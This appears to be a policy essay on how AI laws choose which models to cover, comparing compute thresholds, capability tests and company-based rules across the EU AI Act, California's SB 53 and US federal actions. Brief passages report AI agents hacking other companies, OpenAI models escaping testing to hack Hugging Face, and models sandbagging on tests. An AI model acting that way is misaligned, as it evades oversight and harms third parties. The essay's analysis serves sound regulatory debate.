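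The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibitions and later deadlines for high-risk systems among the changes. The Omnibus did not change the systemic-risk threshold in Article 51. The Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026, which marks every amended passage, shows no amendment to that article.

### Designation below the threshold

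The Commission may also designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, regardless of the compute used to train it, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. No official in California, New York or Illinois can designate individual models in this way.

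Annex XIII of the act lists the criteria the Commission must consider when designating general-purpose AI models. Springlex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the list, which starts with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute or substitutes for it such as cost and energy. Among the other criteria, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* mentions the model's capabilities, number of users, scalability and access to tools.

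These criteria could cover a small model that performs as well as a large one, perhaps because its developer distilled it from the large one. They could also cover a model of middling ability that many European businesses depend on, since the act refers to equivalent capabilities *or* impact. The criteria don't mention dangerous skills such as designing toxins, although tests of such skills could count as evidence of capability.

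Both articles limit the designation power to "a general-purpose AI model", so the Commission can waive the compute threshold but not the generality test. If the Scientific Panel found that the invented protein-design model could produce new toxins more reliably than any chatbot, the Commission still could not designate it. The power therefore partly corrects for the weakness of compute as a measure of general ability, but it does not cover dangerous specialised models.

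The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

More detailed criteria may be slow to arrive. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal Commission document from early 2026 listed them among the Commission's lower-priority rules. The Commission can designate models under Annex XIII in the meantime, but providers of models below 10^25 FLOP have little basis for judging how likely that is.

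### The harms in the code of practice

A provider whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. Under the act, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, be able to spread at scale, and significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That definition is too broad for a company to test a model against without something more specific.

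The more specific list is in a voluntary code that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* divides it into chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk. Under the Safety and Security chapter, a provider must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier to cause, or more destructive.
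- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding vulnerabilities automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The code's first three risks resemble the harms in the American laws but are defined more loosely. The code sets no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Its cyber risk also includes help to human attackers, so it covers a gang that uses a chatbot's instructions to attack a power grid. The state definitions seem to leave that case out. Manipulation has no counterpart in the three state laws.

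The code also requires providers to look for risks beyond these four. A provider must list other possible risks under the act's five broad headings, which range from public health to society as a whole, using what it knows about the model, similar models and past incidents. It then decides which of those risks are systemic. The European Commission's statement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four fixed risks.

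This duty to search is wide, but a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a provider can set aside a harm that far weaker models cause just as well. If ordinary scripts and cheap models already serve swindlers as well as the invented chatbot that helps them defraud pensioners, its provider has a decent argument that the risk isn't systemic. The provider would have to assess the risk if the chatbot could hold thousands of long, persuasive conversations that no weaker model could sustain. In both cases the provider must consider whether the risk is systemic, which SB 53 doesn't require.

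### From identifying a risk to accepting it

The code sets out a cycle for dealing with each risk. The provider first writes a framework for how it will assess and limit systemic risks. For each risk it identifies, it develops scenarios of how the harm might occur.

Next, the provider analyzes the risk by gathering outside information, such as research and incident reports, and testing the model. The tests may include question sets, red-teaming, and *uplift studies*, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. The provider uses the results to estimate how likely and severe the harm is. The code also calls for outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

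The provider then compares the result with acceptance criteria it set in advance. For the four fixed risks, these must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. For example, a company might define a lower tier at which a model can explain published biology and a higher one at which it can guide a graduate student through making a pathogen. It might accept a model in the higher tier only if safeguards block nearly all requests for such guidance. The criteria must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities that users later find.

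The provider may go ahead if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must strengthen its safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict the model, withhold it or take it off the market. After release, the provider monitors how people use the model and updates its assessment when the evidence changes. It also sends a report describing the model and explaining why it found the risks acceptable to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these rules.

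The code sets a bar for release, but the provider decides how high it is. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, criticises this reliance on companies' own criteria. A provider decides what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nothing requires it to disclose that these are choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This would help outsiders compare two companies' thresholds, but the AI Office couldn't use it to determine which was too lax.

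The code also requires a provider to assign four roles within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving independent assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist, finds that this requirement needs more clarification than the code's related measures on resources and risk culture.

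### What signing the code changes

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and DeepSeek were not on the list. Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the act (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

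The act still applies to Meta, which refused to sign the code. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. It doesn't get the code's ready-made method, or the lighter paperwork and greater legal certainty that the Commission offers signatories. It must also work out what it has to do under the act's broad definition of systemic risk without relying on the code's list.

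The Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies. The European Parliament's guide notes that only formal EU technical standards do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. A signatory that implements the code badly can still face enforcement.

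### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year, the AI Office treated signatories of the code that hadn't yet implemented all their commitments as acting in good faith. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office has been able since August 2, 2026 to demand documents, access and evaluate models, and require providers to reduce risks. In serious cases, it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €1.5 billion for a company with €50 billion in turnover and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for a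 company with €100 million.

An additional regulation, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, took effect on August 10. It covers how providers must give access to their models, how the Commission picks independent experts, and how a company can see the file and answer preliminary findings before any fine.

The AI Office needs people who can test frontier models to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The Scientific Panel can help, and the AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models. Even so, the office will depend heavily on what providers tell it. In its FAQ, the European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues"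 with providers as its first tool of choice, before and after August 2026.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in early December the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked other companies, and that it could open formal investigations before the end of the month.

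## The case for compute first and catastrophe second

Most defenders of these laws agree with the usual complaint that the number of operations in a training run is a poor measure of danger. They want to use compute to select which models are examined, then base the precautions the developer must take on the results of the examination.

### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler make this argument most fully. They treat compute as an "initial filter" that regulators use to decide which models to watch and which models companies must spend money on testing. The test results then determine which safeguards those models need. They argue that a rough measure can justify a fairly cheap requirement, such as notifying the government or running tests, but that an expensive or final one, such as withholding a model, needs a measure closer to the risk itself.

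Suppose developers release 200 general models in a year, and ten of them took more than 10^26 operations to train. Four of the 200 could help someone make a nerve agent, and three of those four are among the ten large ones. If compute determined the safeguards, the law would also heavily restrict the seven large models that couldn't help. If compute only selected models for testing, the developers of those seven would pay for the tests but avoid the restrictions. Assuming each test costs $1 million, testing the ten large models would cost $10 million and find three of the four dangerous ones. Testing all 200 would cost $200 million and find one more.

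Using compute as a first filter keeps the burden of false alarms small, but it does nothing about a dangerous model that falls below the threshold and so goes untested. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and they leave those partly to other regulation. In the EU, the Commission could still designate such a model as posing systemic risk. The laws in California, New York and Illinois provide no such power.

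Regulators in other fields also use rough filters. Heim and Koessler's examples include the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then does a full ecological assessment. The comparison makes compute look like a slightly better filter than it is, because a contaminant, unlike a training run, is itself harmful.

SB 53 follows the filter idea fairly closely. A large developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must describe how it tests for dangerous capabilities, and it bases its precautions on the test results rather than the operation count. Heim and Koessler had a reservation about the EU's act because crossing its compute threshold triggers a duty to reduce risks. They hoped the code of practice would tie particular safeguards to test results, and the code's capability tiers now do roughly that.

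### Why the filter should be compute

A developer knows its planned compute before training starts, so it can protect the weights against theft from the first day. Capability tests come too late for that, and they can't easily prove that an ability is absent, because a slightly different prompt may bring it out. A developer can also pick the tests that suit it, or a model can deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. By contrast, a developer that cuts its training compute to stay below the threshold will normally end up with a weaker model.

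Heim and Koessler also considered estimating risk directly, which would be ideal, but there is little historical data to base the estimates on. They considered *effective compute* too, which adjusts the operation count for improvements in algorithms, but researchers haven't agreed on how to calculate it.

Outsiders can check compute, too. Cloud companies already bill customers by the hours their chips run, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds* points out, so they could confirm a developer's total without seeing how the model works. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns, citing an earlier AI policy in New York, that a law may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. SB 53 doesn't require cloud companies to confirm developers' compute totals.

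Another argument for a compute threshold is that it spares developers with small budgets. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, and for 10^25 about $7 million. Those figures assume cheap chip rental and leave out salaries and failed experiments. Few universities or start-ups can spend that much on one model. The California Legislature's findings in SB 53, in AGORA's copy, call for tracking the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A low threshold would also burden officials with more models to oversee. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, only two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time the article appeared.

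The cost barrier falls over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost about $35 million after two years and under $20 million after four. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that more models could cross the threshold as a result, which would widen the law's scope without an amendment.

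New abilities can appear abruptly, as GPT-3's arithmetic did, and developers may not notice them before release. Thorough testing is slow and needs specialists, so defenders of this approach would concentrate it on models that go beyond anything people have already studied. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* adds that if the leading developers discover a dangerous ability first, governments and other companies can prepare defences before cheaper models acquire it. The argument assumes that the largest training runs produce the most capable models.

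### Why the list of harms is short

Someone could accept the compute filter and still want a longer list of harms. The case for a short list starts with harms that cannot be repaired. Heim and Koessler observe that harm that has already happened is the most direct evidence of risk, but that this evidence arrives too late to prevent the harm. They conclude that large and irreversible harms in particular call for measuring risk in advance.

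When swindlers use a chatbot to defraud pensioners, prosecutors can charge them, victims can sue, and by the hundredth case the courts and banks know a good deal about how the fraud works. If a chatbot helps someone release a lethal virus, there is no series of earlier cases to learn from, and no court can order a remedy for thousands of deaths. The company may also be unable to pay the damages, and liability deters a company only up to the value of what it stands to lose.

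The defenders add that other law already deals with lesser harms, or could. Heim and Koessler would set no compute threshold for most AI rules. Discrimination depends largely on where someone uses a model, so they would regulate uses such as hiring and schooling. Copyright and privacy problems arise with models of every size, so they would apply copyright and privacy rules to all general-purpose models. They also think tort and criminal law shouldn't depend on compute.

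*The California Report* gives a more practical reason in its chapter on incident reporting. It advises starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have sometimes made important reports hard to find among trivial ones. Officials would then review the reports and widen the criteria where necessary. SB 53 follows the first half of this advice by defining catastrophic risk narrowly, but no agency can widen the definition.

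The argument from irreparable harm applies better to deaths than to property damage. A company with $50 billion in revenue could probably pay for $1 billion of damage, which is enough to count as a catastrophe under SB 53. A company with $20 million in revenue could not, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less. If the law should act in advance because liability is weak, the small company needs the advance duties more, yet SB 53 gives it lighter ones. Defenders can reply that small companies rarely train frontier models, but that is an argument about cost and likelihood, not about whether the harm can be repaired.

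A short list of catastrophic harms is easier to defend where other laws cover lesser harms well, and that coverage varies from place to place. The EU has detailed rules for AI in hiring, credit and similar uses in the same act that covers general models. In the United States, much depends on the state, and Colorado has narrowed its law on AI discrimination.

### Choosing a threshold in California

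*The California Report* describes four kinds of threshold and recommends that lawmakers choose, by default, the one that best matches what they want the law to achieve.

| What the threshold measures | Example | Aim it suits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Sparing small companies | Small companies can build influential models |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Concentrating on expensive models | Weak guide to risk |
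| The model itself | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Preventing misuse of dangerous skills | Few tests that everyone trusts |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Preventing large-scale disruption | Known only after release |

SB 53 addresses weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so by this standard its threshold would naturally be a test of the model itself. The Legislature instead used training compute and added a company revenue test. The report partly supports that compromise, since it describes thresholds based on risk tests and impact as promising but not yet practical. It gives less support to a fixed number, recommending that lawmakers be able to change both the metric and its value, because better algorithms, distillation and heavier use of inference compute all weaken the link between training compute and risk.

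Arnold and Bernardo (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, raise the same concern in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comment on the report's draft. They accept that every threshold is somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit of 65 miles an hour instead of 66. They prefer compute thresholds to tests of company size and would pair them with capability tests. But they call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They expect that a law without updates will eventually cover harmless large models, miss dangerous small ones, or do both.

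Legislators often hesitate to let an agency change a law's scope because they fear the agency will end up regulating ordinary chatbots. Arnold and Bernardo suggest writing the limits into the statute. The statute could, for instance, let an agency extend the law only to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain, or that substantially raise the risk of a named harm. The "at least one domain" condition would let the agency add a leading protein-design model, which SB 53 excludes at any size.

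They cited SB 1047 as a cautionary example because they thought it had lost every provision for updates except an adjustment for inflation. They overlooked a state agency's power to reset the bill's compute thresholds. Their warning applies much better to SB 53, which passed five months after they wrote and which only the Legislature can update.

### Narrowness as a merit

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, supports SB 53 because the law is narrow. Its *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that experts have not agreed on standards for dangerous AI behaviour, so detailed technical rules or official approval before release would be premature. In its view, disclosure and incident reports leave companies free to experiment and give the state information for better rules later.

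This defence fits poorly with Heim and Koessler's. The Reason Foundation praises the law for responding to demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones, while the argument from irreparable harm is that nobody should wait for a demonstration. Both can support a law that mostly requires disclosure, but they lead to different conclusions when the information disclosed is alarming and no one has yet died.

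The foundation has its own doubts about the law. It says algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, so a fixed compute threshold will miss newer models that match older ones with less compute, while still covering inefficient old ones. Large developers must also regularly summarise their assessments of internal use, even if nothing has changed, and the foundation worries that this is paperwork from which the state may learn nothing. It warns that if the reports become checklists, legislators may turn to heavier regulation.

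### How long "later" lasts

In SB 53's findings, the Legislature concedes that smaller models may become dangerous and leaves them to a later law. This is a reasonable way to handle an uncertain technology. A Carnegie Endowment report describes the dilemma that governments may lock in bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and says the law "will not, and should not," be the final chapter.

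SB 53 collects its evidence mainly from frontier models and gives no one the job of determining when models behind the frontier have become dangerous. Incident reports on smaller models are voluntary, and the Department of Technology's yearly review is meant to keep the law's definitions matched to the frontier. California's register of agency reports does not yet list any review as filed (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

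A law that postpones a requirement can set a date for it. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. The finding about smaller models includes no date or test.

California is already revisiting SB 53, though not because of small models. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request came after OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 18, less than a year after signing SB 53, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

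The results came two months later in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which proposes independent testing at every stage of development, power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI systems that design their own successors. It also proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, which, taken literally, would drop the scope test for those standards.

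This partly supports the defenders. The break-in involved a model from OpenAI, a leading developer of the kind their filter selects, and the governor mainly wants to strengthen the duties. But people noticed the break-in partly because OpenAI is large and closely watched. SB 53 would not require a little-known company to tell anyone if its model did something similar.

New laws also take time. California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote for urgency (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A bill that passes in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028, some 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, as the Reason Foundation says, a developer could by then use about 3 × 10^25 operations to match a September 2025 model trained with 10^26. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites a faster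 estimate for language models, a doubling every nine months, which would lower the figure to about 1.2 × 10^25.

The defenders' best reply is that frontier models give early warning of what smaller models will be able to do. If tests show that a frontier model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, smaller models will probably be able to do it a few years later, and legislators can start drafting. Regulating smaller models later is then workable as long as the frontier's lead is longer than the time it takes to pass a law. Someone must also act on the warning before a smaller model causes harm, since the reason for listing catastrophes is to prevent them. The warning only helps with dangers that appear at the frontier first, and a protein-design model could become dangerous without any chatbot having shown the same danger earlier.

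## The case for following the hazard, whatever the model's size

A law meant to stop people from making nerve agents with AI could apply to any model that can help make them. On this view, coverage should depend on the dangerous ability rather than the size of the training run, so the law would cover a small program that runs on a laptop as well as a trillion-parameter chatbot if both had that ability.

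### Newsom's two objections to SB 1047

Governor Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) is the best-known statement of this view. He wrote that the key question is whether to regulate a model based on the cost and computation behind it or to evaluate its actual risks regardless of these factors.

One was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. The other was that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

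The concern about small dangerous models is a reason for the law to cover more models, while the concern about harmless uses is a reason to reduce the duties on large ones.

The complaint about harmless uses also applies poorly to weapons. Suppose a bank uses the invented large chatbot only to tell customers when its branches open. The same weights could help someone make a nerve agent, and a thief who copied them could ask about anything. Where a model is used therefore matters much less to the danger from its theft than to the risk of a wrong diagnosis or an unfair loan decision.

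Newsom asked for rules informed by evidence about how AI capabilities are developing, and he agreed with the bill's author that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he did not propose a way to find the dangerous small models. A year later he signed SB 53, which eases the burden on large models but does nothing about small specialised ones.

### The technical critique

Two months before the veto, the AI company Cohere published a more technical version of the argument in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer. The primer draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, who called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Cohere builds language models, so it has a commercial interest in the rules.

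Cohere disputes that more training compute means more capability, and that more capability means more risk. Developers can make a model more capable without more training compute, for example by removing duplicates from its training data or by giving it tools. The primer notes that Meta's Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

That comparison weakens the case for compute thresholds less than it seems to, because it counts parameters, not operations. By the usual formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters takes as much compute as training one with 180 billion if the smaller model trains on 22.5 times as much text. Developers often train small models on a great deal of text, so the gap is smaller when measured in operations.

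Cohere points out that a weak model trained on harmful data can still produce harmful output, and that safety training can make a strong model less dangerous. It compares a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by wattage, without asking whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. Like Newsom's complaint about harmless uses, this argument is stronger for everyday harms than for weapons.

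Cohere also raises problems with counting training compute. Some products pass the output of one model to another, or send each question to whichever of several models suits it best. Adding up the models' training compute may exaggerate the risk, but counting each model separately may miss what they can do together. A single threshold also treats different kinds of model unevenly. Multilingual models, for example, need extra compute for every language, so they reach the threshold sooner. Developers can also game the rules, as they could have done with the lower biological threshold in Biden's order by keeping the share of biological data down.

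Cohere would keep compute only as one measure among several. Its main alternative is a threshold that adjusts automatically by covering models that score in the top percentiles on a regularly updated set of tests. Each kind of model would have its own ranking, so the law would cover a leading protein-design model, which would be ranked against other biological models instead of chatbots.

But percentiles measure how a model ranks against others, not how dangerous it is. A law that covered the top 5% of protein-design models would cover them even if they were all harmless. If a fifth of all protein-design models later became able to design new toxins, the same law would leave out three-quarters of the dangerous ones.

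### Rules based on biological capability

Biosecurity researchers have a particular reason to dislike compute thresholds, because biological tools vary so much. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead distinguishes the danger that chatbots might help novices learn what experts already know from the danger that tools trained on biological data might help experts design viruses deadlier or more transmissible than any known one. Many research groups in different countries build these tools fairly cheaply, and Halstead expects compute to be a less reliable guide to their risk.

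Halstead proposes that governments first list dangerous abilities, such as predicting whether a virus could evade a vaccine, and estimate how much risk each one adds. Officials would then search published research for tools that have these abilities. Depending on what they found, they might fund work on safeguards, issue guidance or, eventually, require developers of the riskiest tools to get approval before publishing them. The assessments would stay confidential because they could draw attackers' attention to dangerous information.

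Testing these tools is dangerous, which is a reason to rely on reading papers instead, even though that may seem a weak substitute. People who test a chatbot can compare its answers with what experts already know. But a tool that designs a new virus produces information nobody had before, and building the virus may be the only way to find out whether the design works.

The drawback is that a literature review finds tools only after they are published. Anyone can download most leading biological tools, and users can easily remove their safeguards. By the time officials found a dangerous tool, they could no longer recall every copy.

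Halstead also recommends requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen every order for dangerous sequences. This rule addresses the hazard at the point where a design becomes a physical object, so it avoids the problem of choosing which models to cover. It works the same way whether the customer used a large chatbot, a small biological tool or no AI. Screening too could fail as the tools improve, because they may become able to design agents that don't resemble any known pathogen.

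### Circular scope

A law that applies only to models with a dangerous ability is circular. Until someone tests a model for that ability, nobody knows whether the law applies to it and can require the test.

The law could avoid this circularity by requiring every developer to test. But it would then cover every model, and a student who fine-tuned a small chatbot would have to pay for a chemical weapons evaluation. Or it could require tests only from developers who suspect a problem. That would exempt careless developers and give careful ones a reason not to look too closely. Biden's executive order had already faced this difficulty, and resorted to a threshold of 10^26 operations as its interim criterion.

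Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided". They see capability thresholds as a supplement that may become more important later.

The circle is a problem for a duty to test, but much less of one for a duty triggered by what a developer already knows. If someone discovers that a model of any size gives expert help with nerve agents, a statute could require them to tell the government and stop distributing the model, without requiring anyone to run a test first. Such a law would miss every danger that nobody had looked for, but it would cost developers of harmless models almost nothing.

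### The dual trigger

Another option is to make the first test easy to run. Vanschoren (2025) proposes this in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which published it without endorsing it. The study recommends a "dual trigger" for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. One trigger is high general capability, and the other is a demonstrated tendency to cause particular harms. Evaluators would measure that tendency with *safety benchmarks*, which are standard sets of tasks designed to provoke harmful behaviour.

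Every general-purpose model would first go through an inexpensive set of tests. Most would measure general ability by combining scores on several ordinary benchmarks. Others would test for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps through conversations with simulated users. A model that scored below a set level and showed no warning signs would normally need no further testing.

Models that score above that level would then undergo more expensive tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Any model meant for a high-risk field, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, would also undergo these tests, however low its score. A group of experts from several disciplines would set the level, and the study suggests revising the benchmarks about every six months.

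In the earlier invented example, suppose the first round costs $10,000 per model and 20 of the 200 models go on to tests that cost $1 million each. The total is $22 million, compared with $200 million for fully testing every model and $10 million for testing only the ten largest. The extra $12 million over testing only the largest is worth paying if the first round catches the dangerous small model that the compute filter missed.

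It may well miss that model. The first round tests for manipulation and loss of control, but not knowledge of weapons or hacking. Vanschoren warns that a general reasoning test might not reveal dangerous biological knowledge, and that a model behind the frontier could still help with a nuclear attack or a cyberattack. A small chatbot fine-tuned on virology papers could therefore get a mediocre score, raise no red flag and never reach the biological tests. The exception for high-risk fields might still catch it, but only if its maker designed it for such a field or said it was meant for one.

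The study is also unclear about whether a model must meet both triggers or only one. It recommends classifying models on "a combination" of capability and harmful tendencies, but it also credits safety benchmarks with finding dangerous models regardless of their general intelligence. If both triggers are required, weak but dangerous models are out of scope. If either is enough, someone has to run the safety benchmarks on weak models too, which removes much of the saving.

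The hypothetical protein-design model would not undergo even the first test, because the proposal covers only general-purpose models. The proposal would also still depend partly on compute, since the Commission's rule of thumb of 10^23 operations would help determine which models undergo the cheap tests.

Some of the tests are not ready. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity benchmarks fairly mature, but says the evaluation of manipulation and loss of control is in its early stages. Those are the two dangers the first round would have to detect cheaply. A developer might also train a model to do well on a known benchmark, although some benchmarks include secret questions to make this harder.

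Even so, the proposal avoids the circularity for general-purpose models. Every provider would have a small duty, and the result would determine which providers also have the larger duties. This would fit fairly easily into European law, which already requires some paperwork from all these providers.

### The federal response to Mythos

In 2026 the US government acted on a model's demonstrated capability, without using a compute threshold. In April Anthropic announced it was limiting the release of its new model, Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. The announcement alarmed officials who had until then opposed safety rules, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

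Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, contains no figure for compute, cost or revenue. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough on a classified cyber benchmark to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose.

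*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes covered models as highly capable and general-purpose. The order has no such condition. Under its wording, a small model built only for hacking could qualify if it scored well enough. The order follows only that one hazard, so a model that could design a new toxin would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

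Ten days later the Commerce Department used a compulsory measure. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence for certain items. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The letter required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers to comply.

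The order at least has a test, even if it is secret, whereas the letter only named the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company believed the cause was a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Kim (2026) writes in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* that Reuters obtained the letter and reported that it cited possible use by Chinese and Russian military intelligence.

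Anthropic objected that the method had exposed only minor, known flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find. The company was defending its own product, but if it was right, a rule based on the hazard should have covered those models too. The letter could not cover them because it named only one company's models.

The restrictions were brief. On June 26 the Commerce Secretary allowed listed American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 without a licence (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The department ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*.

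The order remains in force, and officials finished the voluntary framework in August. They decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covers.

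This secrecy creates another version of the circular problem. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government, as hightechir's newsletter *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry in the industry that companies officials haven't briefed may stay away because they know too little about the scheme.

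It is also debatable how voluntary the scheme is. On June 26, while the export directive was still in force, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress argues that the treatment of Anthropic had shown other companies what the consequences of refusing might be.

Critics have suggested fixes that keep the focus on capability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, and proposes that federally funded research centres do the assessments. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a public screen, based on compute or capability, alongside the secret benchmark. This would resemble Vanschoren's two rounds, with an open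 first round that tells developers whether to expect the second.

The Mythos case shows that a government can act on a dangerous ability within weeks and without relying on a compute threshold. But it is weak evidence that governments can find such abilities in small models. Mythos came from a leading developer, so a compute threshold would very probably have covered it too. Officials knew about the ability because Anthropic had tested the model and announced the results, and a little-known company with a small hacking model might have done neither.

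The administration then shifted its focus from the abilities of particular models to how companies are run. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Those commitments apply whichever of a company's models turns out to be dangerous.

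## The case for regulating the company instead of the model

A law can also select companies directly, however much computing any one of their models took. The main argument for this comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan's Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on broadly capable models counts, meaning models trained on diverse data to do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. They think five to ten American firms are developing AI at the frontier.

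The proposal uses characteristics of the company to decide whom the law covers, and it imposes duties that apply to everything risky the company does. A law could adopt either part without the other, and the case for the company-wide duties is stronger.

### Risks that no single model carries
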